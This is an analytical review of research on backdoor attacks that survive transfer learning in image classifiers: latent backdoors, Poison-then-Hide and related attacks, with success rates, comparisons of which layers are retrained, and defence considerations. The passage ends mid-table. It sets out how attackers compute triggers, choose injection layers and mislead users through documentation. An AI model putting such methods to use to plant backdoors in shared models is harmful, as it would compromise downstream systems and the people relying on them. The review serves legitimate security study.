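In step 2 of the construction, the attacker computes the trigger's colours. To test whether this is necessary, Yao and colleagues repeated the traffic-sign attack with 100 random patterns. The success rate stayed below 20%, and the student's clean accuracy became unpredictable. They report consistent results for the other three tasks. Yao adds that the success rate for plain white, yellow and blue triggers stayed below 5.5%. A trigger with no effect would score about 6% if the student spread German signs evenly over its 17 classes, so the plain triggers may have had no effect.

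Yao and colleagues explain that the computed pattern gives the training in step 3 a better starting point. The pattern already moves triggered images some way towards the target's features, so training only has to adjust the weights to close the remaining gap. The attacker can choose the trigger's position and shape but not its colours, which come from the calculation. The plain yellow square that Gu and colleagues used on stop signs would probably not work here.

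The surrogate data are much easier to collect. With images of only two other people, the face attack still succeeded 83.6% of the time, and eight people were enough for 100%. For irises, 32 of the 480 available people were enough. The number of images per person also mattered little. In the face task, four images per person gave 100% success and two gave 93.1%. If the attacker still used all 31 people in that comparison, four images each meant 124 photographs of strangers, in addition to his 45 of the target.

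The choice of injection layer limited the attack more strictly. The earliest layer at which the attack worked well was the first fully connected layer for digits (layer 3), faces (layer 14) and irises (layer 14), and the last convolutional layer for traffic signs (layer 6). Yao and colleagues write that success dropped considerably at earlier layers, but they do not give the rates. They say training often failed to converge there because the convolutional outputs are so large, at about 25,000 numbers in VGG-Face compared with 4,096 at layer 14. They expect that an attacker with far more data and computing power could inject the backdoor earlier, and leave this to future work.

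An attacker who cannot inject before layer 14 of 16 needs users to retrain at most the last two layers. The preprint assumes that users follow the advice in the teacher's documentation. In the dissertation, Yao instead argues that people use transfer learning because they lack the data to train a whole network, so they will retrain only the last few layers anyway. The four tasks test neither assumption, because the researchers chose K themselves.

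The experiments also do not test whether all students inherit the backdoor when their tasks differ. Yao and colleagues list the ability to compromise many students through one infected teacher as a main advantage, but they describe only one student task for each infected teacher, with small changes to K for faces and irises. The claim that all students inherit the backdoor rests on the lemma, which places no condition on the student's other classes, although the distance from φ to the nearest boundary depends on them.

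### Three trials with separately collected photographs

In the controlled tasks, the attacker's images of y_t came from the same dataset as the student's training images, which Yao and colleagues call the "ideal" scenario. A real attacker would photograph the target or search the web for images, so the attacker's φ might fit the victim's images less well. The three trials address this problem.

| Trial | Attacker's images of y_t | Student's training data | Success, all images | Clean accuracy | Success, one image (average) | Clean accuracy, one image (average) |
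|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US stop sign | 10 or 16 phone photographs | US sign dataset, 17 classes | 100% | 88.8% | 67.1% | 87.4% |
| Irises | 5 crops from web headshots | 160 phone photographs of 8 people | 90.8% | 96.2% | 77.1% | 97.7% |
| Politicians | 10 web headshots | 1,700 video frames of 13 people | 99.8% | 97.1% | 90.0% | 96.7% |

For the first trial, Yao and colleagues used smartphones to photograph stop signs on a US street. In their preprint, they mention 10 pictures when describing the set-up but "all 16 images" when reporting the result. Yao kept both numbers in the dissertation, and the conference slides give no count. The single-image result does not depend on which number is right.

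The traffic sign trial is weaker evidence than it looks that the attack works on a class the teacher has never learned. The US stop sign was not one of the teacher's classes, but the German dataset already contains a stop sign that is also a red octagon with the same word on it, so the teacher had probably learned features that fit the US sign well. The digit and face tasks more clearly involve unlearned classes. In the face task, the student's 65 people do not appear in VGG-Face's training data.

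The preprint and Yao's dissertation also give different examples of the danger. In the preprint, a car misidentifies a speed-limit sign with a sticker on it as a stop sign and brakes in the middle of the road. In the dissertation, the sticker is on a stop sign, which the car misidentifies as a speed-limit sign before driving into an intersection. The target class in the experiment was the stop sign, so the result supports only the preprint's example. For the dissertation's example, the attacker would have to target the speed-limit sign.

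For the iris trial, the attacker found headshots of his target on Google and cropped them to the eyes. He used the public CASIA collection of iris images as surrogate data. The student model learned from photographs that eight volunteers from the laboratory took of their own irises with their own phones. Although these three sets of images came from different sources, the attack succeeded 90.8% of the time with five images of the target and 77.1% with one.

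The politicians stood in for the future president in the White House scenario. According to the preprint, the attacker collected ten low-resolution headshots of each of nine leading politicians from Google, while the student learned from frames of high-resolution YouTube videos of members of Congress. In their slides, Yao and colleagues instead describe the target pictures as coming from "grainy YouTube videos". If the slides are correct, the attacker's and the victim's pictures were less independent than the preprint suggests. The student also seems to have learned all 13 people in one training run. Adding a new president to a system already in use would be a slightly different test, though the argument that the student inherits the backdoor is the same.

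The attack's success rate was only slightly lower with separately collected pictures than in the controlled tasks. With one image, the average fell from 70.1% to 67.1% for signs, from 78.6% to 77.1% for irises and from 92.4% to 90.0% for faces. With all images, only the iris attack's success rate fell by more than a fraction of a point. The comparison is most direct for signs, where the student's dataset stayed the same, although the target changed. The iris student had to distinguish 8 people instead of the 520 in the controlled task, and the politician student 13 instead of 65. Fewer classes usually leave more room around each one, so φ can be further off before it crosses a boundary. This may have hidden some of the harm that mismatched pictures do to the attack.

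Yao and colleagues call these attacks "real-world", but they built all the students themselves and did not attack a system in use. Their students must give every image one of the known labels, whereas a door-access system might reject a face when its best match is poor. The success rates count how often y_t came first, regardless of the student's confidence, so we cannot use them to work out how many triggered images such a system would let through. Yao and colleagues also don't report the accuracy of students built from clean teachers in the three trials, so we cannot tell whether the infected teacher lowered the politician student's accuracy, which was 97.1%, as it had lowered accuracy in the controlled face task.

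### Several targets in one teacher

In the politician trial, Yao and colleagues also planted backdoors for several candidates in the same teacher. The success rate stayed close to 100% with up to three targets and then fell gradually, to 60% with nine targets. The student's clean accuracy hardly changed. Yao and colleagues attribute the decline to the number of triggers, because each one adds a constraint on the same weights and makes it harder for the training in step 3 to converge. They note that ordinary backdoors show the same trend.

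Targeting more candidates can still raise the attacker's overall chance of success. Suppose all nine are equally likely to win and nobody else can. If he has backdoors for three of them, there is a one-in-three chance that the winner is among them, and his trigger then works almost always, so his chance with a given image is about 33%. With nine backdoors, the winner is always covered and the trigger works 60% of the time, so his chance is 60%. If three candidates were far ahead of the rest, he would do better to target only those. These chances apply only if the White House builds its system on his teacher and freezes the layers he recommends, which is far less likely than any of the outcomes above.

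### Digital triggers

The researchers photographed real stop signs, but those pictures show the target class without a trigger. They added the trigger to the test images digitally. In his dissertation, Yao says this study and almost all earlier work make the unrealistic assumption that triggers are "merely digitally edited pixels". The sticker on a road sign and the tattoo on a face illustrate what an attacker might do, and the success rates do not apply to them.

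A digital trigger covers the same pixels in the same colours every time, but a sticker on a sign moves across the picture and grows as a car approaches, and its colours change with the light and the camera. This variation could be a serious problem for the latent backdoor because the attack needs a computed pattern. In the 2019 defence tests, blurring the images lowered the attack's success rate. An attacker could try to make the pattern more robust by varying its size, position and brightness during training, but Yao and colleagues do not describe doing so.

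The next chapter of Yao's dissertation does use physical triggers, on faces. Sunglasses, dots and face tattoos worked well, but earrings did not, which Yao attributes to their position off the face. The attacker in these experiments plants an ordinary backdoor by adding pictures of people wearing the object to the training data, and does not have to compute a pattern because the model can learn to respond to the object itself. The results make it plausible that a face tattoo can serve as a trigger, but the experiments did not test whether a printed or tattooed version of a computed pattern would still move a face's features close enough to φ.

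### Later accounts and independent tests

Several later works describe the 2019 experiments without adding to the evidence. They include Yao's dissertation and that of the paper's second author, Li (2023), *Identifying and Mitigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Networks in the Wild*, which has a chapter on the study. Gao and colleagues describe the attack in their review and use the original paper's Musk example. The high success rates in these works all come from one group's measurements.

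A close replication would start from a teacher that has never learned y_t. One team would infect it. Another would build a student with the first K_t layers frozen, without knowing the trigger, and then measure how often the student classifies images as y_t with and without the trigger. In an independent test in 2026, Jin and colleagues found a flip rate of 1.89%, far below the 100% that Yao and colleagues report for three of their tasks. The two results do not contradict each other, because Jin and colleagues retrained every layer of the student.

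## Experiments that vary which layers are retrained

Lemma 1 applies only to students that leave the first K_t layers unchanged. Experiments on students that retrain any of those layers have produced conflicting results. After users retrained the whole network, the latent backdoor succeeded on none of the triggered images in one study and on 95% in another.

### The 2019 sweep on faces

Yao and colleagues varied the freezing depth K from 0 to 15 on their face task, with the backdoor at layer 14 of the 16-layer teacher. Each time, they froze the student's first K layers and trained the rest on the same images. The attack success rate fell to 0% when training updated any layer before layer 14. The student's clean accuracy also fell as training updated more layers.

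The backdoor depends on the weights of the first 14 layers together mapping triggered images close to φ. Training the student changes some of those weights to classify clean faces better, and nothing in that training keeps triggered images near φ. The effect of a small change in an early layer can also grow through later layers.

A success rate of 0% does not establish Yao and colleagues' conclusion that retraining wipes out the trigger. The student had 65 classes, so if the trigger had no effect and the student spread the images evenly, about 1.5% of them would fall into y_t. The spread may have been uneven, or the trigger may still have gathered the images around one point, which now lay in another person's region. In the second case, the attacker would gain nothing, but the user's system would misidentify anyone who carries the trigger. Counting how often the trigger changes the student's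 answer would separate the two cases.

The loss of clean accuracy is easier to explain. The student overfits, as Wang and colleagues' face student did in 2018, because it has so many adjustable weights and only about 6,000 training images, or roughly 90 per person. Its new classification layer has about 266,000 weights (4,096 inputs for each of 65 classes), and layer 15 has 16.8 million. Layer 14 takes in about 25,000 numbers and has just over 100 million weights, while the 13 convolutional layers before it have about 15 million in total.

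The attacker's chosen layer is therefore also the one with the most weights for the user to retrain. A user might avoid much of the overfitting by retraining a single convolutional layer and the new classification layer while freezing layers 14 and 15. This would break the lemma's condition while training far fewer weights. Yao and colleagues report results only by the number of early layers frozen, so the sweep does not test this.

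### Why the user cannot tell how far back to retrain

A user has to retrain layer K_t or an earlier one to break the lemma's condition, but only the attacker knows K_t. The user cannot infer K_t from clean accuracy and cannot measure the attack success rate without the trigger.

An attacker can use the teacher's documentation to mislead even a cautious user. Suppose the attacker injects the backdoor at layer 14 and recommends freezing the first 15 layers. A user who retrains one more layer than advised still freezes the first 14, and in the controlled experiments the attack succeeded every time in that configuration.

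Yao and colleagues suggest that the user estimate K_t, either by judging from the teacher's architecture how early an attacker could inject a backdoor, or by running the attack on the downloaded teacher to find the earliest layer at which it works. They then recommend fine-tuning "the layers after that". Taken literally, this would leave the backdoor in place, because the lemma holds however the layers after K_t are changed. The user would have to retrain the estimated layer too.

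Such an estimate also depends on the user's own resources. If the user's trial attacks fail at every layer before layer 14, but a better-equipped attacker injected the backdoor at layer 10, retraining from layer 14 onwards leaves the backdoor working. Retraining every layer avoids the guesswork, but it requires more data than most users of transfer learning have.

### Full fine-tuning on the teacher's own dataset

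Pang and colleagues found nearly the opposite when they compared attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes. They averaged each result over ten infected models, with 100 triggered images per model.

| Attack | No retraining | Classifier only | Every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent backdoor | 100.0% | 100.0% | 95.3% |
| Input-model co-optimisation | 100.0% | 99.9% | 88.7% |
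| TrojanNN | 91.5% | 89.6% | 27.1% |
| *BadNets* | 72.4% | 72.3% | 30.4% |
| Reflection backdoor | 79.2% | 77.0% | 12.4% |

Input-model co-optimisation adjusts the trigger and the weights together. In TrojanNN, the attacker computes a trigger that strongly activates chosen neurons. The reflection backdoor uses a trigger that looks like a faint reflection of another picture.

In this comparison, the teacher and the student are trained on the same dataset, so the target class is one of the ten that the teacher was already trained on. This removes the difficulty that the latent backdoor was designed to overcome. The effect is clear in the *BadNets* row, where replacing the classifier barely changed the success rate, from 72.4% to 72.3%, although a new classifier should break the link between the trigger and an output label. This is probably because poisoned training had already given many triggered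 images features like those of the target class, so a new classifier that learns this class from clean images also assigns the triggered images to it.

Pang and colleagues also replaced the usual single-layer classifier with a two-layer network, a Bayes classifier, a support vector machine and a random forest. The latent backdoor succeeded at least 99.8% of the time with all four. This supports the step in the lemma's proof that later layers cannot undo a close match in features, including for classifiers that work very differently from a neural network's last layer. But *BadNets* also kept a success rate of 64.7% to 73.5%, so the latent backdoor is not the only attack that can survive a change of classifier when the class stays the same.

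The attacks differ much more when the user retrains every layer. The latent backdoor's success rate fell by 4.7 percentage points, while that of BadNets fell by 42. Input-model co-optimisation also kept most of its success, which Pang and colleagues attribute to how it and the latent backdoor optimise the model. A high initial success rate does not explain the difference by itself, since TrojanNN fell from 91.5% to 27.1%.

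The 95.3% figure is good evidence that the backdoor can survive without frozen layers, but weak evidence about whether it would survive in the setting Yao and colleagues propose, where the student has to learn a class the teacher never had.

### From ImageNet to CIFAR-10

Pang and colleagues also infected a teacher on one dataset and tested the trigger in a student trained on another. When the teacher used their ten-class subset of ImageNet and the student used CIFAR-10, the latent backdoor succeeded 10.0% of the time, the rate expected from a trigger with no effect when there are ten classes. *BadNets* succeeded 77.0% of the time, TrojanNN 26.9% and input-model co-optimisation 14.3%. Most attacks also failed from CIFAR-10 to the ImageNet subset.

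Pang and colleagues suggest that the stronger attacks fit the attacker's training data too closely and so transfer badly. That may be part of the explanation, but the meaning of "the target class" after the dataset changes also matters a great deal. The attacker computes φ from his own training data, which ties the trigger to one of the ten ImageNet classes. Where they report the transfer results, Pang and colleagues do not explain which CIFAR-10 class counts as the target or which layers the student retrained.

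One possibility is that the target keeps its position in the list of outputs. If the attacker aimed at the third ImageNet class, the success rate would measure how often the student puts images into the third CIFAR-10 class, even if the two classes are unrelated. By the lemma, the attack should then fail even with every early layer frozen, because the student's class is not the one that φ represents.

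This reading could also explain why *BadNets* was so successful. Its trigger is tied to an output rather than to the features of a class. Because both datasets have ten classes, a student could start from the teacher's classification layer instead of replacing it, and some of the connection between the trigger and the third output might survive. If Pang and colleagues instead matched the classes by content, the latent backdoor failed on a class where it should have worked, and the 10.0% is much stronger evidence against the claim that students inherit it.

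The change in image size may have contributed too. Both experiments used a three-by-three-pixel trigger, which covers 0.9% of a CIFAR-10 image but only 0.02% of a larger ImageNet image. If a student enlarges CIFAR-10 images to ImageNet size after the attacker has added the trigger, the trigger becomes seven times as wide as the one the attacker trained with.

### Full fine-tuning on new tasks

In 2026 Jin and colleagues ran the latent backdoor as a baseline for their own attack, which is meant to survive full fine-tuning. Their teachers were trained on ImageNet, and every layer of the students was retrained for tasks with new classes. The target was "parking lot" for RESISC, a set of aerial scenes, and "no tumor" for the tissue images of Camelyon17. For UC Merced, another set of aerial scenes that includes parking lots, the attacker used images from RESISC while the student was trained on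 UC Merced. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, while CLIP and DINOv2 are transformer-based image encoders.

| Student's task | Teacher | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Expected with an inert trigger | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RESISC, 45 classes | ResNet-50 | 92.46% | 2.26% | about 2.2% | not given |
| RESISC, 45 classes | CLIP | 93.10% | 1.88% | about 2.2% | not given |
| UC Merced, 21 classes | ResNet-50 | 87.79% | 5.43% | about 4.8% | 0.14% |
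| UC Merced, 21 classes | CLIP | 92.45% | 6.20% | about 4.8% | 0.62% |
| Camelyon17, hospital absent from training | ResNet-50 | 83.34% | 57.02% | about 50% | 1.89% |
| Camelyon17, hospital absent from training | DINOv2 | 98.50% | 33.87% | about 50% | 2.49% |

The column for an inert trigger assumes that classes are equally common and errors are evenly spread. On the aerial scenes, the latent backdoor did no better, or hardly better, than an inert trigger would. The same is true of the 57.02% on Camelyon17, where the flip rate was 1.89%. If half the images show no tumour, a student that correctly labels 90.3% of the healthy images and 76.3% of the tumour images has an accuracy of 83.3% and labels 57% of all images "no tumor", with or without the trigger.

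The DINOv2 result is odder because the trigger evidently pushed images mostly out of the class the attacker wanted. Half the images are healthy and the student's accuracy is 98.50%, so it should put between 48.5% and 51.5% of clean images into the target class, y_t. It put only 33.87% of triggered images there. The flip rate doesn't capture this because it counts only movement into y_t. On its own, it would make the trigger look almost harmless, even though the trigger seems to have turned many healthy samples into false alarms.

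These results are consistent with the 2019 sweep, but they do not isolate the effect of retraining. Jin and colleagues do not report results for the latent backdoor with frozen early layers, so we cannot tell whether their version worked before the student's training changed it. They also limited triggers to changing each colour value by at most 8 levels out of 255, whereas the original experiments used an opaque square that could take any colours, which gives the attacker a stronger signal.

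The missing check matters most for CLIP. After the latent attack, the CLIP teacher's accuracy on ImageNet was 85.93% in both the RESISC and the Camelyon17 experiments, with no measurable spread across five runs. An attack that changes the weights would be unlikely to leave accuracy identical every time, so the injection may have barely altered the model. If so, the results would be at chance level whichever layers the student retrained.

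The attack changed the ResNet-50 teacher, whose ImageNet accuracy afterwards was 74.05% in one experiment and 63.76% in the other. When the student was then trained on RESISC, ImageNet accuracy fell from 74.05% to 13.11%. That student differed greatly from its teacher, so the ResNet-50 results are more useful for judging the effect of full fine-tuning.

### Frozen layers without matching features

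The opposite experiment is to freeze nearly every layer and see whether any backdoor survives. In *On Feasibility of Server-side Backdoor Attacks on Split Learning*, Tajalli, Ersoy and Picek (2023) did this with a backdoor tied to a label. In split learning, several clients keep their data private and run the first layers of a network, while a server runs the rest. They tested whether a malicious server could plant a backdoor without touching the clients' images. The attack mostly failed, but on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) it produced one network in which the trigger succeeded 100% of the time.

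They joined the two parts of that network, froze every layer except the last, and retrained that layer on clean images. On MNIST, the success rate fell to 57.41%, with a clean accuracy of 99.45%. The success rate fell to 0.25% on handwritten letters and 3.2% on pictures of clothing.

The MNIST result shows that freezing layers does not guarantee that a backdoor survives. The student kept all the teacher's features and relearned the same ten digits, yet the backdoor's success rate fell by almost half. Freezing keeps the triggered images in the same place in feature space, but whether a new classifier still gives them the attacker's label depends on whether they lie among clean images of that class. This attacker had trained the teacher only to output the label, not to place triggered images among those clean images.

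In the two-dimensional example from earlier, classes A and y_t have averages (4, 0) and (4, 4), and the boundary between them is the line where the second coordinate is 2. Suppose an ordinary backdoor puts triggered images at (12, 3). The classifier labels them y_t because 3 is above the boundary, but there are no clean images nearby. A new classifier might have a slightly tilted boundary that still passes through (4, 2) but rises by 0.15 for each unit to the right. Clean images near the two averages keep their labels, but at a first coordinate of 12 the boundary is now at 3.2, so the triggered images are labeled A. A latent backdoor that puts triggered images at (3.8, 3.7) would survive the same tilt.

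When Pang and colleagues retrained only the classifier of a model backdoored with *BadNets*, the attack's success rate barely fell, so backdoors that tie a trigger to a label do not all behave like the one in split learning. Poisoned training may happen to give triggered images representations close to those of the target class's clean images, whereas the latent backdoor's loss function trains the model to do this directly.

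The results on letters and clothing have a simpler explanation. Tajalli and colleagues always used class 0 as the target, but in those datasets class 0 is not the digit zero, so neither student had a class that the teacher had linked to the trigger. The success rates were below the 10% expected from a trigger with no effect and ten equally common classes, which suggests that the students still assigned triggered images disproportionately to certain other classes.

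### Adapters and frozen encoders

Many users now adapt large models without changing the original weights. With low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a user keeps a layer's weight matrix W fixed and trains two much smaller matrices, A and B. For an input h, the layer then computes

Wh + BAh

instead of Wh. The teacher's weights stay frozen, but the layer's output changes. Lemma 1 needs the output of layer K_t to stay the same, so it covers an adapted student only if all the adapters come after that layer. With adapters in earlier layers, the student belongs with those that retrain them, although its updates have less freedom.

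Jin and colleagues report one student trained with LoRA, which updated 2.54% of its parameters. They tested their own attack on it, not the latent backdoor, so the result doesn't show how well the latent backdoor would work under LoRA. The 2019 experiments with digit and iris students do cover the case where a user freezes the whole encoder and trains only a new classification layer (K = N − 1), though with older kinds of network.

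### How fast ordinary backdoors fade

Success rates measured only after training don't show how quickly a backdoor disappears. Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) tracked this over many epochs in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*. They put backdoors in classifiers of German traffic signs, using a small checkerboard in the corner of the image as the trigger, and then fine-tuned the classifiers on a smaller set of 3,158 Belgian signs.

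The *BadNets* backdoor faded slowly during fine-tuning. A "handcrafted" backdoor, which an attacker makes by editing the weights of a finished network, was gone after one epoch. Both backdoored models misbehave on the trigger before fine-tuning, so testing a teacher with its trigger would not have predicted which backdoor would last longer.

Bober-Irizar and colleagues deliberately chose ten kinds of sign that appear in both countries. Because no class was new, the test is closer to Pang and colleagues' experiment on a single dataset than to a latent backdoor's task. They also measured accuracy on signs with the trigger, which rises as the backdoor weakens, and did not count how many signs received a chosen label. The rates of decay are informative, but they cannot be compared with an attack success rate.

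With gradual decay, the 30.4% that *BadNets* kept on CIFAR-10 may be one point on a falling curve, and a longer or shorter training run might have given a different number. The same could be true of the latent backdoor's 95.3%. "Every layer retrained" describes which weights may change, but not how much they change.

### Why the results disagree

The bound derived earlier for a linear classification layer helps here: a triggered image at distance e from φ gets the label y_t if e < r. Suppose that retraining moves the triggered image's features by at most s and moves φ by u. Their new distance from each other is at most

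e + s + u

and the image still gets the label y_t if this is less than the new value of r. A latent backdoor can therefore survive changes in the early layers if the changes are small. It can also survive larger ones if they happen to move triggered and clean target images in the same direction.

How far features move depends partly on how far the weights do. Jin and colleagues prove a bound on this for gradient descent over the student's whole dataset. Let θ_0 be the weights at the start and θ_T the weights after T steps with learning rate η. Let γ be the length of the loss gradient at the start, and let β limit how fast the gradient can change from one set of weights to another nearby. Each step moves the weights by η times the current gradient, whose length is at most γ plus β times the distance already travelled. Adding up the steps gives

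‖θ_T − θ_0‖ ≤ (γ/β) · ((1 + ηβ)^T − 1)

When ηβT is small, the right-hand side is roughly γηT.

The bound is proportional to γ, which measures how strongly the student's data push the weights to change at the start of retraining. If the teacher was already trained on CIFAR-10, retraining on it should give a small γ and change the early layers little. γ should be larger when a teacher trained on everyday photographs is retrained on tissue samples. This fits the contrast between the 95.3% on CIFAR-10 and the chance-level results on new tasks.

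The bound cannot prove that this is the whole explanation, because it gives only an upper limit on how far the weights can move, and that limit becomes very loose after many steps. A new classification layer with random weights can also make γ large on familiar data.

In the face sweep, the student moved from one set of faces to another, and a student of a clean teacher could reach more than 97% accuracy with the early layers frozen. The new task therefore required little change to those layers, yet retraining them destroyed the attack. Clean accuracy also fell, which suggests that the layers changed anyway as the student overfitted its small dataset. So the number of images, the learning rate and the length of training probably matter, as well as whether the target class is new.

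The attackers also had different data. On CIFAR-10, the attacker and the student drew on the same dataset, so φ should have closely matched the student's images of the target class. In the face task, the attacker had 45 images of the target. When the match is closer at the start, retraining can move the features further before they cross a boundary.

None of these comparisons changes one factor while holding the others fixed. A decisive test would infect one teacher with two backdoors, one aimed at a class the teacher already has and one at a class it lacks. It would then retrain every layer of a student that includes both classes. Comparing the two triggers' flip rates after each epoch would show how much of the disagreement comes from the class being new.

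The table sets out the main results by what the student retrained and whether it had to learn a new class.

| Study | Backdoor and student task | Layers retrained | Target class new to the teacher? | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Latent, faces | Last one or two of 16 | Yes | 100% |
| Yao and colleagues | Latent, faces | Any before layer 14, and all later ones | Yes | 0% |
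| Pang and colleagues | Latent, CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10 | Classifier only | No | 100.0% |
| Pang and colleagues | Latent, CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10 | All | No | 95.3% |
| Pang and colleagues | *BadNets*, CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10 | All | No | 30.4% |
| Pang and colleagues | Latent, ImageNet subset to CIFAR-10 | Not specified with the result | Unclear | 10.0% |
| Jin and colleagues | Latent, RESISC (ResNet-50) | All | Yes | 2.26% |
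| Jin and colleagues | Latent, Camelyon17 (ResNet-50) | All | Yes | 57.02%, flip rate 1.89% |
| Tajalli and colleagues | Label-tied, MNIST to MNIST | Last only | No | 57.41% |
| Tajalli and colleagues | Label-tied, MNIST to letters | Last only | Yes | 0.25% |
| Bober-Irizar and colleagues | *BadNets*, German to Belgian signs | All, with no freezing mentioned | No | Fades slowly; no targeted rate |

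## Teachers built to survive retraining of every layer

The 2019 attack relies on frozen layers. To work without them, a backdoor must survive changes to all the teacher's weights and also make the student predict a class that the teacher never had. Several later attacks meet only the first requirement, because they target a class the teacher already has.

### Attacks on classes the teacher already has

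In *Backdoor Attacks against Transfer Learning with Pre-trained Deep Learning Models*, Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2020) claim to defeat defences that retrain the model. Training on clean images barely changes the weights of neurons that those images never activate, so a backdoor built on such neurons should survive fine-tuning. A defender could delete neurons that are never active, so the attacker picks ones that are seldom active but whose removal would make the model less accurate.

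The attack by Wang, Nepal and colleagues still depends on frozen layers. They assume that the student freezes the first K layers and that the attacker knows K. The trigger makes the model output a label it already has, such as "normal" for a brain scan. They also compare "partial" with "full-system" tuning, but these terms describe how much of the network the attacker alters, not how much the student retrains. Their best evidence that the backdoor resists defences is a success rate of 95.4% on face images under a defence, compared with 31.5% when the attacker did not plan for it. They introduce this comparison as a test against both pruning and fine-tuning, then discuss the figures as results against pruning alone. The comparison does not show that the backdoor survives in a student that retrains every layer.

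Ning, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Hibernated Backdoor*, removed the need for frozen layers by making fine-tuning activate the backdoor. When a model trains on an image, the gradient gives the direction in which its weights should change. The attacker prepares the model so that the gradients from clean images carry as much information as possible about the gradients that would teach it the backdoor. A user who fine-tunes on clean images then unknowingly teaches the model the backdoor as well. On handwritten digits, the trigger succeeded 0.16% of the time before fine-tuning and 98.22% afterwards. In Ning and colleagues' test on ten ImageNet classes, the attack's success rate held steady or rose as the user retrained more layers, while the latent backdoor's fell steeply.

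Ning and colleagues criticise the latent backdoor for assuming a frozen feature extractor and a victim whose data contain the target class. Their attack assumes that the model has the target class from the start and that the user's data resemble the attacker's. In their digit experiment, the target was 0 and all the images came from one dataset. Jin and colleagues later tried this attack on students that had to learn RESISC's 45 classes of aerial scene. It succeeded 12.30% of the time with a ResNet-50 teacher and 2.10% with CLIP, no better than an inert trigger.

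*Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* (2024) presents another way to make a backdoor return. The attacker masks an existing backdoor, mainly by adjusting the model's last layers, and the user disturbs the mask by fine-tuning either a few layers or all of them. This could restore a lost connection between a trigger and an output, but it does not explain how the trigger could become connected to a class that the user adds later.

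### The idea of Poison-then-Hide

Jin and colleagues try to solve both problems. Their attacker does not know which layers the student will retrain and cannot see or influence the student's training. But he must anticipate the kind of task and the meaning of the target class well enough to collect surrogate data. To subvert a pneumonia detector, for example, he might gather public chest X-rays.

The 2019 attack targets φ, a fixed point in the output of layer K_t, so it works only if that layer stays unchanged. Poison-then-Hide instead targets the model that results from the student's training. The attacker uses surrogate data to train several students, then searches for a faint pattern that makes all of them predict y_t but doesn't have that effect on the original teacher. A pattern that works on several separately trained students is more likely to work on one the attacker has never seen.

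The attacker then trains the encoder on the future task and the backdoor together, so that it classifies clean surrogate images correctly and triggered ones as y_t while keeping most of its ability on its original task. During this stage the model has outputs for the future classes, so the attacker can give triggered images a false label, as in *BadNets*. Before release, he suppresses the model's response to the trigger.

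Jin and colleagues expect the joint training to protect the backdoor because it ties the trigger to features the student will need. If the teacher already has good features for recognising parking lots, training a student on the "parking lot" class should change those features less.

### Results after full fine-tuning

The experiments use six image datasets and four encoders (ResNet-18, ResNet-50, CLIP and DINOv2), with five random seeds for the main results. In the first set of tests, the attacker's surrogate images and the student's training images are separate samples from the same dataset. The teacher for SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, was trained on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles. The other teachers were trained on ImageNet.

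The table compares Poison-then-Hide with the most successful earlier targeted attack in each test. FAB, the attack from *Watch your steps*, simulates a user's fine-tuning so that a language model will misbehave after the real fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues applied it to images.

| Student's task | Teacher | Clean accuracy | Poison-then-Hide success | Best earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 10 digits | ResNet-18 | 97.37% | 54.10% | 53.81% (Hibernated Backdoor) |
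| RESISC, 45 scenes | ResNet-50 | 92.87% | 87.05% | 22.40% (FAB) |
| RESISC, 45 scenes | CLIP | 95.10% | 60.41% | 2.10% (Hibernated Backdoor) |
| Camelyon17, 2 classes | ResNet-50 | 99.15% | 97.78% | 97.42% (FAB) |
| Camelyon17, 2 classes | CLIP | 99.27% | 73.30% | 59.88% (FAB) |

The RESISC results are the clearest evidence that a backdoor can survive full fine-tuning and produce a class the teacher lacked. With 45 classes, chance would account for only about 2%, compared with the observed 87.05%. On Camelyon17, if the healthy images kept their label, the trigger changed the student's prediction for about 96% of tumour images with ResNet-50 and 47% with CLIP.

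Jin and colleagues write that their attack, Poison-then-Hide, outperforms the earlier ones by 64% on average, but the differences in their full results average only about 45 percentage points. The advantage is very large on RESISC, but on SVHN, and on Camelyon17 with ResNet-50, the best earlier attack did just as well, allowing for variation between runs. Poison-then-Hide is therefore not the only attack that can survive full fine-tuning on new classes, though it worked on a wider range of tasks.

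A harder test used surrogate images from RESISC and students trained on UC Merced, again with "parking lot" as the target. By one measure of the distance between class features, the two datasets are 2.7 times as far apart as two halves of RESISC.

| Teacher | Clean accuracy | Flip rate, Poison-then-Hide | 95% confidence interval | Best earlier targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 89.00% | 87.46% | ±1.55 points | 17.93% |
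| CLIP | 92.27% | 48.91% | ±17.34 points | 0.62% |
| DINOv2 | 91.34% | 39.74% | ±9.21 points | 5.29% |

The wide interval for CLIP means the outcome varied greatly between seeds. An attacker normally releases one teacher and cannot test its backdoor in a student they never see, so the 48.91% average is a poor predictor of whether a single attack will succeed.

On Camelyon17 images from a hospital not in the student's training data, the flip rate was 71.81% with ResNet-50 and 40.47% with DINOv2, compared with 63.26% and 23.15% for the best earlier attacks. In a further comparison over ten paired runs, Poison-then-Hide had a statistically significant advantage with ResNet-50 on both datasets and with CLIP on UC Merced, but not with CLIP on Camelyon17.

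ImageNet accuracy suggests that fine-tuning changed CLIP's features less than ResNet-50's, even though CLIP lost more of the backdoor. This conflicts with Jin and colleagues' suggestion that CLIP is harder to attack because fine-tuning changes its features more. After the student had trained on RESISC, CLIP's ImageNet accuracy was 85.20%, almost the same as before, while ResNet-50's had fallen from 75.58% to 28.96%. However, accuracy is only an indirect measure of how much features change.

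After LoRA fine-tuning, the attack succeeded 54.98% of the time on SVHN, about as often as after full fine-tuning. This was a single run with a ResNet-18 teacher, so it does not show how well the attack would work with adapters on CLIP or DINOv2.

### How closely surrogate data must resemble the student's

The attacker needs little surrogate data. On SVHN, 3,000 surrogate images gave the attack a 55.29% success rate, even though the student trained on about 200 times as many images. With 73,000 surrogate images, the rate was 51.79%, so the extra data did not help.

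The appearance of the images matters far more. Jin and colleagues showed this with teachers prepared using SVHN images and the digit 2 as the target. They compared students trained on SVHN with students trained on MNIST, which has the same ten classes but handwritten digits.

| Student trained on | Tested on | Clean accuracy | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | SVHN | 97.37% | 45.22% |
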